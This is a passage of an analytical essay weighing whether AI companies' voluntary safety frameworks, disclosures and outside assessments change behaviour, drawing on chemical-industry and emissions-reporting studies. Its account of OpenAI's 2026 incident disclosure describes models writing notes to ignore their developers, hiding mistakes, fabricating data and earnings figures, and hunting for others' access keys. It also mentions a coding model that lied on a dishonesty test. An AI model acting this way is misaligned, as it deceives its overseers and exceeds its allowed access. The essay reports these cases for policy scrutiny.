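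There is little sign so far that the assessors have made other people less vigilant. NPR reported that METR's findings on the speed of Anthropic's research had worried people in the field and that some were calling for new regulation. But that report was alarming, and a series of calm ones might have the opposite effect, particularly on legislators who never read the paragraphs about redactions. Transluce warns that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of oversight. If Congress removed the compulsory audits from the FRONTIER Act because companies already had embedded assessors, it would give up a legal power and rely on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Outside scrutiny could then fall even if every assessor did excellent work.

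### What happened when OpenAI published bad news

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had misbehaved (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, an unreleased model related to Astra wrote notes to itself that included directions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 such notes. In another, models hid mistakes and invented missing historical data while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol. In a third, a model searched online for other people's access keys, then fabricated earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.

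Reporters mostly treated the announcement as a sign of trouble rather than progress, which is evidence against the idea that bad news from a company reassures people by making the company look honest. Fried and Sabin wrote that it was increasingly clear the Hugging Face break-in was not a one-off. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) used that quotation as its headline and added that OpenAI's systems had hidden errors. OpenAI blamed both its own inadequate security controls and the unexpectedly fast progress of its models, but many outside security specialists had been offering a less flattering explanation, that basic precautions could have prevented many incidents of this kind.

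It is much harder to tell how much the disclosure increased scrutiny, because people were already watching OpenAI closely. The company had published its report on the Hugging Face break-in in late August. Four days before the disclosure, Altman promised to admit embedded assessors, so the disclosure cannot have prompted that promise. California's subpoena and METR's brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved and worked together both concerned the break-in. The break-in therefore accounts for most of the visible response, and the six incidents gave reporters and researchers more to ask about.

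OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July with a system card that included Apollo's tests for deception, but it first disclosed the training incident in September. The earliest of the six incidents had happened eleven months before that, in October. Throughout that time, outsiders could read system cards to learn how OpenAI's models behaved, but they had no way of knowing that these cases were missing.

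OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents. Any employee can report a suspected incident, and can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosing it. The company will publish a case within six working days if it needs no further investigation, and within twelve if it needs a little. Complicated cases will take longer, especially if they involve other organisations. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably be one of these, although OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. California's deadline for reporting serious incidents is 15 days, so state officials could learn of such a case well before researchers or journalists do.

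## Do voluntary programmes change what companies do?

AI companies have published safety frameworks only since 2023, and nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved without them. The American chemical industry has a longer record with voluntary safety programmes. Its trade association launched one, called Responsible Care, in the late 1980s. Some companies joined and others did not, but the law required both groups to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Researchers could therefore compare the two groups to test the second premise of the argument against publication, that a company's conduct improves little or not at all.

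### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how Americans came to blame the whole industry. The share with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. A careful company could lose the public's trust because of a competitor's accident, and could do little about it alone.

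The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes covering pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, products and relations with neighbours. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution or accidents. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but specified no amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

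Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. For the first 15 years, members did not need an outside auditor to check these assessments. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association never used its power to expel companies that ignored the codes.

King and Lenox describe two opposing predictions. Members might improve faster than other companies, because executives would shame lagging competitors at the association's meetings and engineers would share good techniques. Alternatively, dirty companies might join to look clean, then make less effort once outsiders stopped pressing them.

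### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox tested which prediction was right using government records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, estimated each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and compared its actual emissions with that estimate. Companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same branch, and they then improved more slowly.

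The companies that joined may have had plants that were harder to clean up. To account for this, King and Lenox ran a second analysis that compared each company or plant with its own record, which removes any difference that stays constant over time. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this method estimates the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. Together, the two analyses provide no evidence that Responsible Care sped up improvement, and only weak evidence that it slowed it.

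The whole industry's toxicity-weighted pollution fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme did more good than a comparison of members with non-members can show, though members would have been the ones to escape scrutiny.

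Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with self-selection differently. They looked for a factor that affects whether a plant's owner joins but doesn't directly affect that plant's pollution. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes joining cheaper because the company already has to do some of the work. When Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Such plants show the effect of membership more clearly than plants whose own circumstances led the company to join.

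A study published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership of the voluntary programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing almost four years of progress.

The method assumes that Dow does not copy its New Jersey improvements in Louisiana. But copying would make members' plants look cleaner than the programme had made them, so it cannot explain why they looked dirtier. The size of the increase in pollution is less certain. In an earlier version, with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction on average, and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in only some of their analyses. Both versions support the premise that conduct did not improve, but the researchers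 did not measure how closely anyone was watching, so neither version shows that members polluted more because outside scrutiny had fallen.

### Fewer accidents, at least in the early years

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. It estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent.

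Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again needed a reason for joining the programme that had no direct effect on accidents. They explain in their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, that federal rules forced companies releasing certain hazardous air pollutants to install controls. These companies had to cut pollution whether they joined or not, so membership brought them good publicity at little extra cost. The controls clean the air leaving a plant but don't prevent accidents such as falls or burst tanks.

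The 69 per cent figure is probably too high. Members' plants had 1.59 serious accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The estimated benefit therefore depends on how many accidents the model estimates members would have had without the programme. That estimate is 4.31, nearly four times the rate at other plants. For the narrower group of accidents that the codes were most likely to prevent, the estimate is 6.70, which is impossible because the total of 4.31 includes those accidents. The main result is also statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and the apparent fall in fatal accidents is not significant even at that level.

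When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Given the members' actual accident rate, that is a fall of about 29 per cent. Matching allows only for differences the researchers could measure, but this estimate is easier to believe. A fall of that size would still save about $180 million a year.

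The benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They thought the programme might have helped mainly its first members, or the rest of the industry might have caught up.

### Why accidents could fall when pollution did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to the costs and benefits of each goal for a company. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention to safety, and workers have an interest in helping them. Fewer accidents also lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution, however, often requires new equipment or a redesigned production process. Several of the chemicals were legal to release, so a company that paid to capture them might get nothing back.

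Responsible Care was better suited to the first kind of problem. A chief executive who had to sign a safety report and face other executives at regional meetings would probably give safety more attention, but signing a report would not provide the money for a new production line.

The two harms also fall on different people. An explosion injures the company's workers and damages its plant, while fumes reach the neighbours. Explosions were also harder to overlook, because employers had to report a death at work to the government within eight hours, whereas emissions appeared as annual figures in a database that few neighbours would think to check. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them separately.

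### What outside certification added

Campaigners had doubts about the programme from the start. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 members' plants and asked nine questions about policies that Responsible Care required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58 per cent responded and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other chemical companies in 1996. When the campaigners repeated their test two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

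In 2002 the association decided to make independent certification compulsory. Audits began in 2005, and all members had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. By 2002 the programme had also lost much of its original purpose, because laws covered an estimated 75 per cent of its original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988 (cited in Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Responsible Care did not prevent regulation of the industry, although it may have delayed some of it.

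Certification does not seem to have made members safer. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in accidents at members' plants after certification began with the change at other plants, to remove industry-wide trends. They found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents, even after accounting for companies' choice to join.

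Serious accidents were so rare that a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. Even the larger sample in the 2014 version of the study contained only 150 accidents in 16 years, about 55 of them at members' plants. Li and colleagues also had to guess which companies had belonged to the programme between 2002 and 2004, because the association refused to tell them.

Emissions are a better test because every plant in the data reports them each year. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the finished version of the emissions study, covers 821 plants and finds no discernible effect on emissions on average. The draft by Vidovic and colleagues reported signs that members' emissions fell further in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have needed time to work.

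A simpler explanation is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting goals and assessing its progress. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a plant with a modest goal and good paperwork could pass.

Certification has looked more useful for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Companies can have an independent auditor certify that they meet it. Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* found that the standard attracted companies with better environmental records and that they improved further after adopting it. ISO 14001 auditors certify management systems, as Responsible Care's do, so what they audit cannot fully explain the difference in results. Companies chose ISO 14001 knowing that they would be audited, which may have deterred those with the most to hide, whereas Responsible Care added audits after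 it had already attracted the dirtier companies.

The gains from ISO 14001 were small, however. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) cites one of the most careful studies, in which certified facilities spent only about a week less out of compliance with the law than other facilities.

### Results from other programmes

Responsible Care is only one programme, and its rules were unusually easy to satisfy. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that companies' environmental performance improved more in programmes with more rigorous internal rules. This counts against treating the second premise as a general law, because a demanding programme may change a good deal even if a weak one changes nothing.

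Coglianese and Nash are less hopeful. Their review found that even programmes with detectable effects usually had small ones, and that voluntary programmes worked best when companies feared regulation or pressure from local communities. They also mention the worry that such programmes reduce the pressure on politicians to act, which would weaken the threat that makes the programmes work.

The threat of regulation also makes the effect of voluntary programmes harder to measure. An EPA working paper (2016) observes that every polluter faces this threat, so differences between participants and non-participants would fade over time. If both groups clean up to avoid a law, a researcher who compares them will conclude that the programme did nothing, even though the whole industry has improved.

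### Companies that reported cuts while their emissions rose

A company can also describe its conduct accurately and still mislead. From 1995 the US Department of Energy ran a registry where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse-gas emissions. By the 2004 reporting year, 417 organisations had used it, according to the department's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006). Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared what electric utilities reported to the registry with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and emissions from non-participating utilities fell.

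Kim and Lyon could check the claims because utilities had to give a federal regulator detailed figures on the fuel they burned. In an earlier version of the study, described in the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), they found that emissions had actually increased in 323 of 550 reports. Lyon said the companies were not lying. The registry let them report on a single project instead of the whole company and choose among several baselines, including a hypothetical one.

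Suppose a utility's emissions rise from 50 million tonnes to 53 million in a year because it is selling more electricity. That same year, it repairs one old power station and cuts emissions there by a million tonnes. It can report a reduction of a million tonnes without misstating any figure.

Participants' emissions may have risen for reasons unrelated to the registry, since these companies tended to be large and to face growing demand. Kim and Lyon found that taking part had no significant effect on how a company's carbon intensity changed, so the registry looks like a symbolic policy.

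Outsiders may not have believed the reports. In the published study, pressure from environmental groups made a company less likely to take part, and Kim and Lyon took this to mean that the groups saw the registry as greenwash. But the earlier version found that participation was more common in states where such groups had many members, so the evidence that campaigners disbelieved the reports is weak.

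The Department of Energy tightened its rules for voluntary greenhouse gas reporting in 2006 and required participants to report on the whole company. By then it had concluded that it had no authority to award the credits that President George W. Bush had promised to companies that made real cuts. *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (Lewis, 2025) recounts this history in response to a May 2025 proposal to drop the requirements for certification and independent verification.

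Compulsory reporting had a clearer effect. Since 2010 power plants that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions, and the government publishes the figures. Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that these plants then cut their emission rates by 7 per cent. But NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) reports that emissions rose by at least 25 per cent at some small plants exempt from the rule. Publication can therefore change what companies do even without a limit on emissions, provided they cannot choose what to publish. Some of the improvement, though, may come from moving emissions to plants the rule does not cover.

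### Which lessons apply to AI companies

AI safety frameworks share the main weakness of Responsible Care's codes. They describe procedures and largely leave the company to decide how much risk may remain. An AI company could complete every review its framework requires and still release a dangerous model, as a chemical plant could pass its audit with high emissions. Outside assessors therefore need to test whether the safeguards work.

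Companies can also choose flattering measures in a system card, as utilities did in the registry. Suppose an old model refused 90 per cent of dangerous requests and a new one refuses 95 per cent. If such requests grow from 1,000 to 3,000 a month, the number the model answers rises from 100 to 150. The company can truthfully report that its safeguards have improved, even though the model gives dangerous help more often.

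The fall in chemical accidents suggests that frameworks will change conduct most where the company itself would be harmed. An AI company whose model weights are stolen loses its most valuable product, so it has a strong reason to guard them even if nobody is checking. Misuse of a model is more like pollution, because safeguards cost money and may annoy paying customers, while most of the victims are outside the company. The comparison is imperfect, since a catastrophe traced to a company's model could also ruin the company.

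A company's willingness to publish may also be a poor guide to how careful it is. The EPA meant its Performance Track programme to recognise environmental leaders, but The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* reports that members were no more responsible than similar facilities outside the programme. The main difference was that members were keener on community outreach. An AI company that publishes long system cards might likewise be better at communicating than at safety.

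The chemical industry's numbers are a poor guide to AI. Researchers could study thousands of plants, many of them outside the programme, and the law gave them a common measure of pollution. Only about a dozen AI companies have frameworks, including all the largest American ones, and there is no measure of a model's risk equivalent to annual emissions. The promises also take a different form. All members of Responsible Care displayed the same name, which King and Lenox thought could act as a "smoke screen" hiding the differences between them. AI companies write their own frameworks, so anyone who reads them can see which company has promised more.

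Like nuclear power, AI has few companies, but they compete fiercely, whereas regulation limited competition between American nuclear operators. Those operators run their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and King and Lenox cite research crediting it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Twice the institute passed its own assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The AI laws in California and New York rely on fines. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". METR's staff inside Anthropic are increasingly well informed, but they cannot penalise the company.

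## How AI companies score against their published commitments

Several groups have tried to find out whether AI companies kept their promises, and whether the promises were clear enough to check. These groups have to rely mainly on what the companies publish about themselves, whereas researchers could judge chemical companies by the emissions that the law made them report.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

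The Seoul promise is the easiest to check because the sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework by a fixed date, the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had one when they signed.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. A company could publish a framework on time and still fall short, because the companies had also agreed on what a framework should contain, such as the thresholds at which risks become intolerable.

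METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, records where the original sixteen stood in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
| Had published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
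| Had published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The four companies in the last row broke their promise. xAI had a framework by December, but experts who reviewed it in 2026 called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nothing in the framework linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

### How researchers scored the White House promises

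Seven companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023, followed by eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. None of them had to produce any particular document. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count.

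The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

Some of these numbers depend on how the researchers treated promises that did not apply to a company. Palantir does not seem to develop frontier models, so it has few weights of its own to protect. In their detailed scores, Wang and colleagues gave it full marks on weight security by default, which would raise the average from 17 to 23 per cent. They also gave full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images to companies whose models produce neither. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way, and without those four indicators it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77 per cent.

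Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and they disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores before resolving the differences in discussion. If they had given points at random, they would have disagreed on about 240. They blamed much of the disagreement on broad phrases in the commitments, such as "protecting children". Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

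### What one point measures

One of the three indicators for weight security concerns insider threats. The companies had promised a robust programme for detecting employees who might steal or leak a model. The table shows how six of them scored.

| Company | Point? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that it has a programme |
| Google | No | It does not clearly indicate that it has one for its Gemini models |
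| Meta | No | It stated an intention to have one but gave no evidence of having done so |
| Nvidia | No | It sells related services but does not clearly say that it uses them itself |
| OpenAI | No | The researchers found no public evidence |
| Palantir | Yes | It received the point by default |

Google may have an excellent security programme, since it has had valuable secrets to protect for decades. It may not describe its defences because doing so could help a thief. If it already has a programme, adding one sentence about it to its website would raise its total from 77 to 80 per cent, level with Anthropic, without making its model weights any safer. Anthropic could let its own programme lapse and keep the point as long as the sentence stayed in its policy.

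Most of the other indicators work in the same way, so a score can understate or overstate what a company has done. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company did not break its word by saying nothing about its security.

The 17 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that companies guard their weights badly, but much better evidence that outsiders have no basis for assuming the weights are safe. A legislator who stopped worrying about theft in 2023 because the companies had promised to prevent it would have found little public evidence a year and a half later to justify her confidence.

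It is also hard to tell from the scores whether signing changed anything. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the rest. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the September group averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspected that the early signatories' business practices fitted the promises better. To measure the promises' effect, they would have needed to know what each company did before signing, and they recommended that future commitments require companies to report this.

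Several companies had published accounts of how they were complying, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of the claims. Meta said it had kept its promise to share safety information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults, without saying whether it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each commitment beside what the company has done about it. This makes the company's claims easier to check but doesn't verify them.

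### Promises too vague to test

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, studied the commitments themselves. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with the passage it is based on, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement.

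Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8. The median was 18. The researchers thought low scores might be natural in such a young field, since the older industries have had decades to develop their methods. So they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice already in use on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 80 on the first of two criteria and zero on the second, and another did the reverse, each would average 40, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 80. A company that did this with the twelve published frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

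The difference was largest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20 per cent, but a company that copied its best competitors would score 75 per cent. Only Anthropic described in detail the role of an executive responsible for risk, although appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

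The 54 per cent may be slightly too high, because scoring required judgment and taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select those where the researchers were generous. The benchmark is also SaferAI's own, since several of its staff helped write the risk-management framework behind the criteria. Neither point is enough to account for a gap of 36 percentage points.

The most important finding for outsiders is that most companies used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on saying how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. Stelling and colleagues concluded that this vagueness makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its commitments. They thought the frameworks were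 more useful to companies developing their own methods than to outsiders trying to hold those companies to account.

Companies can reasonably leave some technical details open, because they are writing rules for models that do not exist yet and an exact promise could turn out to require the wrong thing. But SaferAI also found that it was unclear who has the final say on releasing a model, and uncertainty about future models is a poor reason to leave that open.

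### The Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers much more than frameworks. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, using their own judgment of how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades without publishing the individual ones, so outsiders cannot rework the results point by point as they can with the White House scores.

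| Company | Signed at Seoul | Had a framework by June 2026 | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
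| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

The reviewers gave companies little credit for simply having a framework. xAI has one and scored only slightly higher for it than Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none. But companies without a framework gained some credit for having signed safety commitments. Z.ai and Mistral had signed a promise to publish a framework and then did not publish one.

The index also depends less on what companies disclose than the White House study does, because the reviewers saw test results, lawsuits and press reports. This sometimes let them compare a policy with what the company did. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy earned reasonable marks, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it, which suggests the policy is at least partly symbolic.

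Much of the evidence still came from the companies. The Future of Life Institute says it had to assume official reports were truthful, and that it often could not tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely disclosed little. The institute also used answering its questionnaire as one of the indicators. Disclosure can also draw criticism that a company would avoid by saying nothing. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It admitted that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers criticised the delay.

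Anthropic came first or second in all three assessments, but this agreement is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would give. All three teams read many of the same company documents, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence when it compiled its material on frameworks.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached specified dangers. Some of the pledges now depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but this is an opinion, and the index does not measure the effect on other companies. Anthropic's framework still received the highest grade because it was more detailed than any other company's, even after being weakened.

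### The graders' views and the companies' replies

The graders have strong opinions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement the institute published with the grades. The institute also says openly that it wants to put pressure on companies' reputations.

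The factual findings, such as whether Mistral had published a framework, are more reliable than the grades, which depend on reviewers' judgment. Reviewers with more confidence in the companies might have given a B instead of a C. Grades also shift when the institute adds indicators or reviewers, as it did for this edition.

Four of the nine companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, did not answer the institute's questionnaire. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models and let customers add whatever safety controls they need. It argued that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe. This is a fair reply to some of the index's criteria, and outsiders can test a downloadable model without permission. But it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework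 it promised in Seoul.

The Chinese companies have a different defence. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that it was grading them on self-governance practices that are less common in Chinese business, and that China already regulates advanced AI by law. For the 2026 edition, it gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules. A company that publishes nothing but obeys a strict law could be safer than an unregulated company with an impressive framework.

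### Broken, weakened or untestable

These results are evidence of different things, though people often cite them together as proof that AI companies do not keep their promises. Suppose the company training Heron releases it without any outside testing. Heron is equally untested whatever the company's framework said, but the wording affects whether the company broke a promise. If the framework promised outside tests for every model, the company broke its promise. If the company deleted that sentence a month earlier, it weakened its promise. If the framework had always said that the company would arrange outside tests "as appropriate", nobody can tell whether it kept its word.

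Only the Seoul record clearly shows broken promises. The Safety Index documents weakened ones, and SaferAI found many that nobody could test. A zero in the White House study could mean that a company kept a promise, broke it or never began to act on it. Even the accusation that OpenAI breached its own framework under California law depends partly on the phrase "where appropriate and practicable".

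The difference matters for false reassurance because outsiders are more likely to notice some kinds of failure than others. The Midas Project could point to missing frameworks within days of the Seoul deadline. To notice a weakened promise, someone has to compare the old text with the new one, and people who remember only the old one may stay reassured. A vague promise can reassure people for years because the company never visibly fails to keep it.

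Counting only broken promises would also reward vague wording, as California's fines can. To decide which companies to watch more closely, an outsider has to check how many of each company's promises are specific enough to break.

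## What happened when a safety framework became costly to follow

A company can keep a promise for years without changing anything it does if the promise never requires something the company wants to avoid. Safety policies are easier to judge when following them means delaying a model, giving up computing power or losing customers. Several AI companies have faced that choice since 2023. Some followed their policies, some changed them before going ahead, and some went ahead despite them. A company may also have been reacting to something else, such as an accident or a rival's progress, so the timing of each decision matters as much as the company's explanation.

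### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, five months before it published its first safety framework, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. OpenAI also needs compute, or computing power, to train new models and run ChatGPT.

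The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold by 2027, a fifth of what it had in 2023 would be only 2 per cent of the new total. OpenAI had not said how much it would provide each year, so in 2024 it could have argued that it had three years left to deliver, but the team it had created for the work was already gone. The most likely explanation is that the team was competing with other projects for the same chips. Nobody outside OpenAI could count how many the team received, so the public promise did little to help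 the team get them.

### A clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework says the company may lower its own requirements for a danger if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

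Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, having previously refused to release anything above "medium". This change is smaller than it sounds, and smaller than the addition of the clause about rivals. The 2023 version scored a model's risk after safeguards were in place, so a very capable model with good enough safeguards could have passed under either version.

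Even with its conditions, the clause could let several companies weaken their safeguards because one competitor was careless. Suppose the company training Heron and a competitor have both adopted the clause, and each blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests. A third company releases an equally capable model that blocks 80 per cent. The first two could drop to 81 per cent and still truthfully say they were more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company would apply it alone and might decide that its own change added little to the harm the third company had already made possible.

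OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its 2026 announcements about Astra, so nobody outside the company knows how strictly it would apply the conditions.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had to apply a demanding part of its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed this threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It could not show this for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

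These included classifiers, programs that check what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous content. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the policy, and that it had met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, and fear of a scandal might also have led it to build them. But a company worried only about scandal could have waited for firm evidence that the model was dangerous. The policy required Anthropic to act while it was still unsure, which is a good reason to think the policy made a difference.

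Anthropic also revised the policy on 31 March and 14 May 2025, according to the changelog in the version it published in February 2026. The May revision, made eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with standing access to the systems that process the weights.

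If Anthropic could already have stopped such an employee, the edit made no practical difference. If it could not, it would have had to delay the model or break its policy under the old wording, and it avoided that choice by changing the text. Outsiders cannot tell which is true. Anthropic therefore kept the main promise with a modest sacrifice, but it may have made one part of that promise easier to keep.

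Anthropic had also committed to decide what would halt scaling after ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic cited this commitment when he defended the first version of the policy, in an exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic described its higher levels as "largely undefined" and had dropped the promise to define them first.

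### Rules that companies did not apply

xAI published a full safety framework in August 2025 with an unusually clear limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether AI models make statements they have reason to believe are false. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, which can act on a computer as well as answer questions.

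xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just inside the limit. Its engineers may have worked on the model's honesty until it passed, which is how a limit should work. They may also have improved its score on this particular test without making it more honest elsewhere. The coding model is clearer evidence, because there xAI set a number, exceeded it within days and explained afterwards why the number did not count.

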